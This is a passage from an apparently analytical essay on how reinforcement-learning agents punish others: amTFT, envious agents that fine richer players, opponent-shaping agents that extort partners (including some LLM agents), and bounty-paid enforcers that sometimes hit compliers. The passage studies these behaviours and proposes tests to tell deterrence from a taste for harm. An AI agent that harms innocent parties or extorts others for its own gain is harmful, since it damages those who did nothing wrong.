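   Here s is the current state of the game, and Q is the total reward the partner can expect after making that move.

3. *Waiting for a threshold.* The agent adds up the debits and keeps cooperating until the total exceeds a threshold T.

4. *Setting the length.* It then uses simulations to find a number of steps k for which

   V(cooperation throughout) − V(k steps of defection, then cooperation) > α × total debit

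   V is the partner's expected reward, and α is a safety factor greater than 1. (The main text of the paper prints the left side with its sign reversed, but the proof in the appendix has it this way round.)

5. *Punishing and returning.* The agent plays the defecting policy for k steps, resets the total to zero and cooperates again. The partner can do anything during those steps, whereas tit-for-tat resumes cooperation only after the partner has cooperated.

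The debit depends on the partner's gain rather than the agent's loss. When the partner steals a coin, the partner gains 1 point and the agent loses 2, but the debit is about 1 because a punishment only has to outweigh the partner's gain to deter stealing.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the threat works on a fully informed partner if, in every state, the partner would lose more than d\*/δ from permanent mutual defection. Here d\* is the most a partner can gain from a single deviation, and δ is the value today of a point that arrives one step later. Dividing by δ accounts for the one-step delay between the offense and the start of punishment. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates contain no errors.

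### Results

Lerer and Peysakhovich matched several strategies against each other in Coins, with 1,000 games per pair. One was a grim trigger, which here counted a move as a violation if its own cooperative policy would not have made it.

| Agent | Score of a partner that always cooperates | Score of a partner that always defects | Score against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 109 | 68 |
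| Always defects | −56 | 2 | 2 |
| amTFT | 65 | 32 | 63 |
| Grim trigger | −56 | 3 | 2 |

Only amTFT made cooperation more profitable than defection for its partner, by 33 points. Constant defectors still earned 32 points from it because it tried cooperating again after every punishment. Against them, amTFT averaged −14, compared with −56 for an agent that always cooperates.

The second game was a version of Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent. The evidence from this game is less consistent. The paper's summary says partners score 2.5 points more by cooperating with amTFT than by defecting, but in the full results cooperators and defectors both score −4 against it. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), reports another tournament with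 the same trained policies. Cooperators had an advantage of 2.6 points in that tournament, which supports the 2.5 figure.

In another experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich tested deterrence more directly by fixing one player's strategy in Coins and training a new, selfish learner against it. The learner came to grab every coin when its partner always cooperated or always defected, but it learned to cooperate with amTFT, and both players then earned more.

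### A worked example

Suppose a partner gains 6 points from a violation and loses 2 points from each step of punishment. The enforcement minimum is 6 / 2 = 3 steps, which cancels the gain and leaves the partner indifferent. amTFT requires the loss to exceed the gain, so it punishes for at least four steps. In the table, we assume that it chooses the shortest punishment that satisfies this rule.

| Punishing steps | Partner's loss | Partner's net result | α that leads to this length | Detection rate at which the loss just cancels the gain |
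|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | None | 100% |
| 4 (one extra) | 8 | −2 | Between 1 and 1.33 | 75% |
| 8 (five extra) | 16 | −10 | Between 2.33 and 2.67 | 37.5% |

One extra step is an ordinary safety margin. Five extra steps destroy 10 more points, even though the first one already makes the violation a net loss for the partner. If each step also takes 1 point from the punisher, it gives up 5 points to do that damage. A harm-seeker would do this if its taste for damage, w, were at least 0.5, but so would a deterrer that expected to catch only three violations in eight.

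### Reasons to punish above the minimum

The enforcement minimum rises when the agent misses some violations. If it catches only half, the required loss doubles from 6 to 12, and the minimum from three steps to six.

amTFT sees every move, but many agents don't. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed their follow-up agent for games such as one in which two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. The agent judges its partner by its own catch and defects when its total reward falls below a threshold. A high threshold leads it to punish honest partners after bad luck, and a low one lets cheats go unpunished. In a riskier version of Pong, conceding a point cost 20 points one time in ten instead of 2 points every time. Partners of the new agent earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating, because it took too long to detect them. Partners of amTFT, which judges the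 move rather than its outcome, earned 2.5 points more by cooperating. Harsher punishment of the cheats it did detect would be one rational remedy for the slower agent.

Impatience also raises the minimum. The partner gets its 6 points now but bears the punishment later, so k steps reduce its payoff by a present value of 2 × (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ). At δ = 0.9 the punishment needs four steps to outweigh the gain, and at δ = 0.8 it needs seven. At δ = 0.75 or below, no punishment is long enough. If δ is 0.9 and the agent catches only half of violations, the punishment needs eleven steps. An observer who assumed perfect detection and a patient partner would wrongly count eight of those as excess. Lerer and Peysakhovich had a related problem when they tried to repeat their training experiment in Pong. Deterrence there required a learner that gave great weight to distant rewards, and training such a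 learner was unstable.

Partners that learn by trial and error may need stronger punishment than the calculation suggests. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which five players each contribute 1 point to a shared pot or keep it. The pot triples and is split equally, so a player gets back 0.6 of a point it contributes and gains 0.4 by keeping the point instead. If the other four players all fine a player who keeps the point, each fine needs to exceed only 0.1 to outweigh that gain. But in simulations, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when the punisher had to give up no more than 0.4 points to impose it. A fine of 0.3 worked for every such amount they tried. For their main experiment they chose a fine of 0.7, seven times the theoretical minimum.

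The threshold T can also make a proportionate punishment look excessive. With T = 5, a partner can steal five coins worth 1 point each without a response. The sixth theft brings the total debit to 6, and the agent then takes more than 6 points from the partner. Someone who saw only the sixth theft would think the agent had taken more than six times what the partner stole.

Finally, the punisher may base the penalty on the harm done instead of the offender's gain. For public law enforcement, economists often recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a stolen coin in Coins, this fine would be twice the enforcement minimum.

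### Threats that training never tests

amTFT calculates the length of a punishment when the offense happens. An agent that learns its punishments through training makes no such calculation, so it can keep an excessive threat that it rarely carries out, like the grim trigger that Macé and colleagues describe. Suppose its partners violate the rule in one training game out of a thousand, and it punishes for five steps more than necessary at a cost of 1 point each. The excess lowers its average reward by 0.005 points per game. If no partner ever violates, even a punishment of 300 steps costs nothing.

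Tang and colleagues' results show a similar gap between training and later behavior. Their agent tracks whether its partner defects less after being punished, and punishes less often if the partner doesn't. They also built a version without this adjustment. When agents of the same kind trained together, the two versions earned almost the same reward (24.628 and 24.617 in a variant of Coins) because their partners had learned not to defect. Against a program that always defects, the full version cut back its punishment, while the simpler one kept punishing often. Neither version had a term in its reward for the other player's losses, so the persistent punishment can't have come from a taste for harm.

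Training could still produce a taste for harm. Macé and colleagues suggest that an intrinsic preference for punishing may be simpler to learn than a strategy that works out when punishment is useful. If partners rarely violate, training would also do little to correct that preference. Harshness that first appears after training could therefore come from either a taste for harm or a calculation about deterrence.

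### How amTFT would do on the four tests

Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament amounts to a complier test, but they did not run the other three tests. The results below for those three are predictions from the agent's rule.

**No-future test (prediction: it would still punish).** The rule doesn't check whether the partner can cheat again or will notice its loss, so amTFT would still defect for k steps against a partner that cheats and then loses any chance to cheat again. Coins would be a poor setting for this test because punishing there includes taking the partner's coins, which immediately earns the agent points.

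**Complier test.** The experiments in effect ran this test, and amTFT passed. Partners that always cooperated scored 65 against it, close to the 68 they scored against each other. Against the grim trigger they scored −56, the same as against constant defectors, because it treated harmless differences in how they moved as violations. The grim trigger used policies from the same kind of training as amTFT, with no reward for harm, so failing the complier test does not prove spite.

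amTFT itself can fail if its partner follows a different idea of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, altered Coins so that the arrangement with the highest total score favored one player. A partner with a preference for equality would sometimes take an extra coin to compensate. Versions of amTFT treated some moves of partners following another fair rule as defection and punished them. Stastny and colleagues reduced the problem by having the agent first check whether its partner was following another acceptable rule. The added flexibility has a cost, because a partner that insists on its own preferred rule can exploit it.

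On the **indifference test**, the agent should not respond to the stakes. If later violations lowered the agent's payoff by twice as much but raised the partner's by the same amount as before, k wouldn't change. The agent would also go on punishing a partner that never responds. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that in an infinitely long game, a partner that always defects could exploit the agent's attempts to cooperate infinitely often.

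We predict that the learner passes the excess test, apart from the margin α. The observer would need to know the threshold, the earlier debits and how much the partner discounts the future.

These results match retribution rather than deterrence, even though Lerer and Peysakhovich designed the agent to deter. They worked out in advance which punishments would discourage cheating, then gave the agent a fixed rule, so it doesn't work this out again. One advantage of a fixed rule is that a partner that knows the agent will punish regardless can't escape punishment by cheating at the last moment. Macé and colleagues write that training AI systems to follow such punishment policies might in principle be desirable, although it may be difficult in practice.

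It might also help to increase the harm a violation does to the agent while keeping the partner's gain the same. amTFT would not punish more, but a retributive agent that matches punishment to harm would. A retributive agent that punishes only enough to cancel the wrongdoer's gain would still look the same as amTFT.

### Learners that punish to change what others learn

Tang and colleagues' agent comes closer to deterrence than amTFT does, because its punishment depends on whether earlier punishment worked. The probability that it punishes a defection is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection. After eight failures in ten periods, it punishes one defection in five. The run against the constant defector was therefore a version of the indifference test, which the agent passed by counting past failures, without predicting what its partner would do next.

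In *opponent shaping*, a learner accounts for how its own behavior changes what the other player learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes researchers' surprise when early learners of this type arrived at tit-for-tat without being programmed to, in a game where ordinary learners constantly defected.

Such learners may also use punishment to get more reward than equal cooperation would give them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) first trained an agent to adapt to many different opponents within a single 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, then froze it and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, exploiting its tendency to adapt to make it cooperate on unfair terms and taking a larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards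 cooperation. An extorter would do more damage than equal cooperation requires, and so appear to fail the excess test, but the extra damage increases its own reward.

Language models can also learn to shape opponents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two ordinary learners settled into mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earned 1 point each on average, while a learner facing a shaping agent earned 0.1. A score that low could reflect either hostility or successful exploitation by the shaping agent.

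The mathematics of one shaping method makes the distinction between deterrence and harm-seeking harder still. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula, based on a proof by Duque and colleagues, for how strongly training should reinforce a move. With two players it is

A_own(t) + βγ × [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A_own(k)] × A_other(t)

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. A is a player's *advantage*, or how much better a move turned out for that player than expected. β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ discounts steps further in the past. The part in brackets adds up the learner's own past advantages, so it turns negative when the game has gone worse than expected for the learner. Training then reinforces moves that hurt the other player.

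Suppose the factors multiplying A_other come to −0.5. A move that leaves the other player 4 points worse off than expected then adds 2 to the training signal, so training reinforces it even if the learner loses 1 point by making it. The added term is meant to influence the other player's behavior for the learner's benefit, but after the learner has a run of losses, it rewards the other player's loss just as a taste for harm would. The formula doesn't account for who caused the learner's losses, so a learner trained this way might punish a complier after a stretch of bad luck.

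## Inequity-averse learners that fine richer players

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted amTFT to deter, and its reward included nothing for a partner's loss. A designer who wants cooperation can also end up rewarding an agent for other agents' losses. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave learners a dislike of earning less than others and of earning more, a preference that economists use to explain why people cooperate. Learners that disliked earning less fined other players, and in one of two games this helped the group preserve its shared resource. Hughes and colleagues describe the fines as cooperators punishing defectors. But under the reward formula, a learner gains when any player who is ahead of it loses, whether or not that player has done anything wrong.

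### Two games with a fining beam

Five agents play each game on a grid and earn 1 point per apple.

*Harvest* is the predecessor of HarvestPatch and poses the same dilemma. At each step, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples lie within two squares: 5% with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. Picking from a dense cluster therefore does little damage, and a cooperator leaves sparse clusters alone. A game lasts 1,000 steps.

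In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field watered by an aquifer that slowly fills with waste. More waste means fewer apples, and each game starts with just enough waste to stop growth, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns nothing and takes place away from the field, so each agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean.

According to the paper's supplement, when a beam hits in either game, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50, as in HarvestPatch. A miss deducts no points.

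### The reward for envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues took their formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N players, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N−1)] × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N−1)] × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where r is a player's earnings and each sum runs over the other players. The first sum adds up how far the agent is behind everyone richer, and the second how far it is ahead of everyone poorer. Hughes and colleagues call these terms simplified models of envy and guilt, so α is the envy weight and β the guilt weight.

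The formula needs a change before it can work in a game with many steps. Two agents that eat equally often rarely eat at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would show constant inequality between them. The learners therefore compare running scores, in which older rewards fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the usual discount on later reward, and λ sets how much faster the score fades. At every step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the envy and guilt calculated from these scores. It can also observe every player's score. A "richer" player in this formula is one that has earned more in recent steps, and may not have the most apples overall.

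Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. In a group of five, the agent then loses 5/4 = 1.25 points for every point by which another player leads it, and 0.05/4 = 0.0125 points for every point by which it leads another player.

Ordinary selfish learners failed to cooperate in either game. In Harvest, envy helped considerably, and one envious agent among five was enough to make the group's harvesting more sustainable. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it.

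The pattern reversed in Cleanup. In groups of five guilt-averse agents, two came to clean regularly, while envy did not raise cooperation. Hughes and colleagues explain that a fine can push an agent away from what it is doing but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Fines can work in Harvest because an agent there only has to stop doing something.

The improvement in Harvest was expensive. The groups ate many more apples, but lost a large part of the gain to fines.

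### How envy alone can pay for a fine

Suppose an envious agent fines a richer player, at a cost of c to itself and d to the target. Let k be the number of players richer than the agent, including the target, and suppose the target is still richer after the fine. Nobody will ever meet again, so the fine has no deterrence value. Leaving out the small guilt term, the agent's utility changes in three ways:

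1. It loses c points directly.
2. It falls c points further behind each of the k richer players, which adds k × c to the total gap.
3. The target's lead shrinks by d, which takes d off the total gap.

The overall change is

−c − [α/(N−1)] × (k × c − d)

This is positive when

d/c > k + (N−1)/α

The right-hand side is the damage that one point spent on a fine must do before fining benefits the learner. With N = 5 and α = 5, it gives the following thresholds.

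| Players richer than the agent (k) | Damage each point must buy | Equivalent taste for damage (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.21 |

For example, an agent has 10 points, one player has 20 and the other three have fewer than 10. Envy subtracts 1.25 × 10 = 12.5 points from the agent's utility, leaving −2.5. The agent then gives up 1 point to take 3 from the leader. It now has 9 points and the leader has 17, so envy subtracts 1.25 × 8 = 10 and utility is −1. The fine has raised the agent's utility by 1.5 points without changing anyone's future behavior. Including the guilt weight of 0.05 would lower the thresholds by at most 0.03.

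The more players are ahead of an envious agent, the less it will pay to fine one of them, because paying puts it further behind all the others. It never imposes a fine that costs both sides the same amount, because that would leave it poorer without narrowing the gap to the target. An unconditionally spiteful agent with w above 1 would still pay for that fine.

The beam does 50 points of damage per point spent, more than ten times the highest threshold in the table. An envy weight of about 0.09 would be enough to make using the beam worthwhile, even with four richer players.

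However, apples are worth only 1 point each, so few players have a lead of 50. When a fine wipes out the target's whole lead g, only those g points count as relief from envy, and the condition becomes

g/c > (k − 1) + (N−1)/α

Suppose a fine costs the punisher 1 point. An agent with α = 5 and no guilt gains from fining a player who leads it by more than 0.8 points if that player is the only richer one, or by more than 3.8 points if all four others are richer. A lead of one apple is therefore enough to make fining a lone leader worthwhile. Guilt at β = 0.05 raises the thresholds to about 1.25 and 4.25, because the fine leaves the target far behind the punisher.

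Smoothing strengthens the incentive to fine because a fine lowers the target's running score when it lands and, by a shrinking amount, at every later step. While the target stays ahead, this multiplies the fine's total effect on envy by M = 1/(1 − γ²λ). The agent's own loss of c also lingers in its running score, but it loses the points themselves only once. The threshold for d/c becomes k + (N−1)/(αM). With illustrative values of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, M is about 14.5, and the thresholds of 1.8 and 4.8 fall to about 1.06 and 4.06.

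With the actual beam, the target doesn't stay ahead. At the same illustrative values, a player that eats an apple every five steps has a running score of about 3.4. A hit drops that score to around −47, and it takes about 44 steps to get back above zero. If the shooter has eaten nothing and only this player was ahead of it, the fine spares the shooter 4.2 points of envy at each of those steps. Even if the target goes on eating as before, the discounted total is about 150 points, and the shooter loses only 1 point by imposing the fine.

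### Punishing defectors or fining whoever is ahead

Hughes and colleagues present envy as a way to make cooperators punish over-harvesters. An agent that over-harvests gets ahead of the others immediately, and envy gives them a reason to fine it right then. Deterrence alone would give them a much weaker training signal, because any apples saved appear long after the fine and everyone shares them.

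The fines could deter violations even if the agents simply fine whoever is ahead. In Harvest, a player stripping a cluster usually has a high running score. In Cleanup, players who eat without cleaning earn all the points. An agent that responds only to wealth would therefore fine many violators in both games. But it would also fine a player who does well without overharvesting, for example by working a dense cluster that nobody else has found, while an agent that punishes only violations would not.

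The paper's measures can't distinguish between these explanations. They cover collective return, apples eaten, equality, cleaning and how late in the game agents earn their rewards, but not who fined whom. The supplement contains a mathematical argument for why envy should help, but the argument depends on the assumption that agents mostly fine defectors. The supplement gives two reasons for this assumption: staying away from the agent that fines may itself be cooperative behavior, and agents that fine others may spare one another for fear of retaliation.

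The first of these reasons weakens the evidence from the sustainability results. If players flee from an agent that shoots, they spread out over the map and leave more apples in each cluster, whether it shoots at violators, at the rich or at random. A useful control would replace the envious agent with one that fires equally often at randomly chosen players nearby. If the group still harvested sustainably, we could not infer from its restraint how the envious agent chose its targets.

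There is better evidence that the fining depends on envy. *Social diversity and social preferences* reports that selfish learners in HarvestPatch and Cleanup used the same beam heavily at the start of training, then learned to stop punishing one another. Any deterrent value the fines had was not enough to keep those learners firing. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal and found that effective policing arose only when the signal coincided with over-consumption. This is consistent with agents firing for immediate relief from envy. But a delayed signal would also reward shots at the wrong moment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents responded to wealth or to over-consumption.

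A small experiment in the supplement comes closest to separating deterrence from a taste for harm. In *Take apples*, two players collect apples in separate rooms, and the left room starts with twice as many as the right. The player on the right can press a button that removes every apple the other has not yet collected, but gains no apples by pressing it. Selfish learners did not press the button, while envious ones did.

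Neither deterrence nor retribution explains the button presses, because the richer player had broken no rule and could not have changed its starting share. But pressing the button did not reduce the agent's own reward, so the presses show only that w was above zero. Hughes and colleagues also trained these agents in the apple rooms. In Harvest, wealth and over-harvesting usually go together, so an agent trained there may have learned to respond to either.

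### Later learners with social preferences

Later experiments suggest that envy helps less reliably in Harvest. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, rebuilt the 2018 learner with PPO, a newer training method, and tested groups of seven in a version of Harvest. Groups of ordinary PPO learners averaged 211 points in total. The inequity-averse groups averaged −1,935, with a 95% interval of ±4,576 over eight training runs.

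Only the beam can produce a total that far below zero. One run ending near −15,500 and the other seven near zero would give almost exactly this mean and interval. Each hit lowers the group's total by 51 points, so such a run would involve roughly 300 hits in a 1,000-step game. Mohamed and colleagues likewise report that these agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

This shows that the same formula can produce mutual destruction instead of useful policing. Envy gives an agent a reason to hit any richer agent, including one that polices. The group size, map and training method all differ from those in the 2018 experiment, so this is not a strict replication.

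One comparison from the same study suggests that we can't infer an agent's motive from how much it punishes. In some groups, the agents had purely benevolent preferences, so each gained when the others did well. They could not see the others' rewards and estimated them from a model of their own. In one version, these groups averaged −1,604 points, again with a very wide interval. The agents had no reward for harm, yet at least one group must have fined heavily. Mohamed and colleagues say the estimates were weakest in this game, partly because the large beam penalty dominated what the reward model learned.

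Their best inequity-averse learner in Harvest also estimated the other players' rewards and counted what each player seemed about to earn. It had a weaker envy weight and little reason to fire, and its groups averaged 271 points. A control that only rescaled the agent's own reward reached 302, so the improvement over 211 need not come from any social preference.

In Cleanup, the new study's results match the old one's. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the rebuilt learner's weights separately for groups of three and seven, and the best setting for each group size had an envy weight of zero.

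Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also found no benefit from inequity aversion in Harvest. Pairs of inequity-averse agents earned a combined 0.43 points per step, against 0.49 for selfish pairs, and both kinds of pair had nearly exhausted the apples by the end. The comparison is weak because it appears to rest on one training run for each method. Pairs of agents that valued both the other player's reward and an even split earned more, 0.72, but they tended not to punish free riders, which Wei and colleagues count as a limitation.

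The 2020 HarvestPatch study replaced envy and guilt with *social value orientation*, an agent's preferred balance between its own reward and the average reward of the others, expressed as an angle. An angle of 0° means reward only for oneself, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means reward only for others. The study used only angles from 0° to 90°, so it left out hostile settings, where an agent aims for others to lose. A 2023 follow-up by Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, added a mildly competitive setting of −15°.

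Even an agent with a non-hostile preferred angle can benefit from harming others. The agent loses points according to how far the actual angle is from the one it prefers. Suppose it aims for 45° and has 2 points while the others average 4. The actual angle is 63°, and reducing the others' average to 2 would bring it to exactly 45°. The agent would gain from their loss, just as an envious agent would. The beam is too strong for this, because a hit would lower the average of four other players by 12.5 points and push the angle far past the target, but a smaller fine could benefit the agent.

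### A rich complier and a poor violator

A direct test would vary wealth and wrongdoing independently. An experimenter could take an agent trained in Harvest, stop its training and place it near scripted players that never shoot. Some of these players would pick only from dense clusters and others would take the last apples, and players of each kind would sometimes be richer than the agent and sometimes poorer. Raihani and McAuliffe did something similar with humans by varying how much money thieves started with.

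The table gives the predictions for an agent that expects to meet the target again and can afford the fine.

| Target | Envy | Deterrence | Retribution | Unconditional spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich violator | Fines | Fines | Fines | Fines |
| Rich complier | Fines | Spares | Spares | Fines |
| Poor violator | Spares | Fines | Fines | Fines |
| Poor complier | Spares | Spares | Spares | Fines |

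Suppose an agent has a running score of 3, a complier has 10, and a violator that has just eaten the last apple of a cluster has only 1. The complier is the only player richer than the agent. At α = 5 and ignoring guilt, fining the complier raises the agent's utility at that step by −1 + 1.25 × 7 = 7.75 points. Fining the violator lowers it by 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 points, because the agent loses a point for the shot and falls further behind the complier. If the agent fines the violator and spares the complier, it is acting against its incentive from envy.

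The design has to measure wealth as the formula does, by each player's running score. A complier that gathered 200 apples early in the game and then rested has a low running score, so an envious agent would have no reason to fine it. Because the agents can observe these scores, the experimenter could also swap the two players' displayed scores without changing anything else on the screen. An agent that responds to wealth should then switch targets.

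The poor complier is the baseline. A selfish agent might fine any nearby player to keep others away from the apples, in which case it would fine poor compliers too. The targets should also be equally close and equally easy to hit.

Neither Hughes and colleagues nor the four later studies described here report such a test. Ordinary game logs could provide part of the answer, because players hit by the beam become poor and may continue to violate. In the earlier illustration, a player that had been hit stayed below zero for about 44 steps. If it kept stripping clusters during that time, an envious agent with a score of zero would have no reason to fine it again until the player's score recovered. An agent that punishes to deter or to avenge would have a reason to fire immediately. The analysis would need only the time of each hit, the players' running scores and the number of apples around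 the target.

Knowing the reward formula is not enough to predict the result with certainty. Training reinforces shots that relieve envy, but the network may learn to fire at players who do something that usually accompanies wealth, such as eating in a sparse cluster. That agent would fine the poor violator and spare the rich complier. It would look retributive, although its reward contains no term for wrongdoing. Further training among rich compliers and poor violators would gradually push it back towards fining the rich, because the formula rewards those shots.

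## Learners paid to punish rule-breakers

Hughes and colleagues rewarded their agents for closing a gap in earnings, whether or not the richer player had broken a rule. A designer can instead reward an agent for each rule-breaker it punishes. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* to study how groups learn to enforce rules, including pointless ones. Their agents gain nothing from the target's loss or from its better behavior afterwards, yet they still punish some agents that have followed the rules, which shows how far the complier test can mislead.

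### The foraging game

Eight agents, drawn from twelve that learn separately, spend 1,000 steps gathering berries on a small grid. The berries come in 24 colors and are worth 4 points each. They grow back so readily that the agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to work, after which the agent earns only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, which makes it hard to learn that the pink one was responsible.

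A rule against pink berries can solve this problem if the agents enforce it. An agent that eats a forbidden berry changes color on the other agents' screens, though not on its own. It keeps this mark until someone hits it with a beam. The payoffs of a hit depend on the mark:

| Target | Punisher | Target's change | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 (pays 20, receives 35) | −35 | −20 |
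| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The environment sets which berries are forbidden and applies the marks, so these agents don't have to work out the rule from what their group punishes. But they start with no concept of a rule or a punishment, and must learn from raw pixels what a mark looks like and how to catch a moving player.

Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game. The first had no rule, the second forbade the pink berry, and the third kept that ban and added what they call a "silly rule" forbidding a harmless berry. They trained five populations in the version with no rule and 15 in each of the other two.

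### How enforcement developed

At the start of training, the agents acted at random and often hit unmarked players. These hits soon became rare in all three versions, and fell fastest in the version with no rule. That version is a useful control because an agent that uses the beam there loses 20 points and never gains any. The quick drop in hits suggests that nothing else in the game made harming others worthwhile.

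In the versions with rules, hits on marked players first rose as the agents learned to recognize and catch violators, then fell as the agents ate fewer forbidden berries. The agents learned to avoid the poison only in these versions, and after the initial learning the group earned more than it did without a rule, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The harmless taboo raised the group's earnings further for part of the middle of training. Köster and colleagues explain that the taboo gave agents more violators to practice on early, which also improved enforcement of the rule against poison.

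Accurate punishment did not always last. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the same study, plots the hits on unmarked players separately for each population. Some populations with only one rule learned to spare unmarked players but later relapsed into hitting them often, while no population with two rules relapsed. This is weak evidence that a second rule makes enforcement more stable, because the comparison relies on reading the curves without a statistical test, and the 2022 paper leaves it out.

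The reward was the same before and after the relapses. An observer who arrived during one would have seen agents give up 20 points to take 35 from compliers. Under the cost-benefit model, that requires a taste for damage w of at least 20/35, or about 0.57, but the reward contained no such taste.

Köster and colleagues note that instabilities of this kind are common in deep reinforcement learning, and suggest that the extra practice may have established accurate punishment more firmly in the populations with two rules. A shortage of violators late in training can't be the whole explanation, because the populations with two rules ate fewer forbidden berries at that stage than those with one, yet did not relapse.

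### Why a reward-maximizer hits compliers

Suppose an agent believes there is a probability p that the player in front of it is marked. A shot then earns, on average,

15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20

The average payoff of a shot is positive when p exceeds 20/35, or about 0.57. An agent that is 60% sure gains an average of 1 point per shot, and four in ten of those shots hit compliers.

A harm-seeker fires at a player it knows is unmarked if 35w is greater than 20. Because the bounty equals the target's loss, p and w have the same effect in the two calculations. An agent that is 60% sure of a mark makes the same choice as one that gives the target's loss 60% of the weight of its own, so a single hit on a complier can't distinguish a bounty hunter that is unsure of the mark from a spiteful agent.

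Errors also become a larger share of the hits as violators become rarer. Suppose an agent judges correctly 90% of the time whether a player is marked. If half of the players are marked, 90% of those that look marked really are. If only a fifth are marked, the figure drops to 69%, so about three in ten hits land on compliers. Firing still increases the agent's expected reward at that point, but once fewer than about 13% of players are marked, the agent does better not to fire at all. An observer who saw the proportion of innocent targets rise because more players were complying might mistake the change for growing malice in the agent.

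Agents would still make some errors even with perfect eyesight. The mark disappears after a hit, so if two agents chase the same violator, the slower one may hit a player that is no longer marked. Training also includes a small incentive to vary actions, which can produce an occasional random shot.

Aiming also takes time. If an agent misses the chance to eat one berry while it aims, a healthy agent loses another 4 points and needs p above 24/35, or 0.69, while a poisoned agent loses only 1 point and needs p above 0.60. Poisoned agents should therefore take doubtful shots more often and hit more compliers. They also earn fewer points than the others, so an observer could easily mistake this pattern for envy.

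### Separating error from a taste for harm

An experimenter can make the mark easier to recognize and count the hits on compliers again. Hits caused by poor perception should become rarer, while hits caused by spite should continue. The experimenter should switch off the agent's learning during this test so that its policy stays the same. Keeping the target in view for longer is safer than using a completely new mark, which might confuse the agent. Removing the other agents would also prevent a rival from clearing the mark first.

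Köster and colleagues ran a probe that comes close to a clean complier test. They froze agents at 20 points in training and placed each one in an empty room for up to 30 steps with a single object, either a berry or a marked player. Agents trained with two rules shot the marked player sooner than agents trained with one. But the probe never used an unmarked player, so an agent that shoots anyone in front of it would have produced the same result. That explanation is unlikely, because agents rarely hit unmarked players in ordinary play.

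The probe also ended as soon as the agent fired, so the shot could not improve anyone's later behavior. This resembles the no-future test, but the frozen agent had no way to learn that the room was different. The probe shows that the agent had learned to respond to marked players, but it doesn't establish the motive.

Another option is to raise the penalty for hitting an unmarked player. If that penalty is C and a correct hit still earns 15 points, a bounty hunter fires when p exceeds C/(C + 15). Doubling C from 20 to 40 raises the threshold from 0.57 to 0.73, so the agent should become more selective. But a harm-seeker also responds to the penalty, so a drop in wrong hits is not enough to show that they were errors. The table compares a bounty hunter with an agent that collects the same bounties but also has a taste for damage of w = 0.8, which makes each hit worth an extra 28 points.

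| Target | Bounty hunter, C = 20 | Bounty hunter, C = 40 | Harm-seeker, C = 20 | Harm-seeker, C = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unmarked (p = 0) | Spares | Spares | Fires | Spares |
| Doubtful (p = 0.6) | Fires | Spares | Fires | Fires |
| Clearly marked (p = 1) | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |

Both agents hit fewer compliers when the penalty is higher. The bounty hunter stops taking doubtful shots, while the harm-seeker still takes them but stops shooting players it can see are innocent. The experimenter therefore has to vary both the penalty and the clarity of the mark together. The screen doesn't show the penalty, so the agents would need further training with the new one before the test.

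If the errors disappear when the mark is clear, unconditional spite is a poor explanation for them. Retribution could still explain them, because an agent that wants only wrongdoers to suffer a loss would also punish innocent players by mistake when the mark is unclear.

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni varied the quality of evidence in a similar way with human participants in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010). In each of ten rounds, members of four-person groups contributed to a shared pot and could then pay 1 unit to remove 3 from another member. Depending on the group, the report of what each member had contributed was correct every time, 90% of the time or half of the time, and otherwise showed a random number. With worse information, people punished more often but less severely each time, and many cooperators were punished. When reports were wrong half of the time, groups ended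 up poorer than groups that could not punish.

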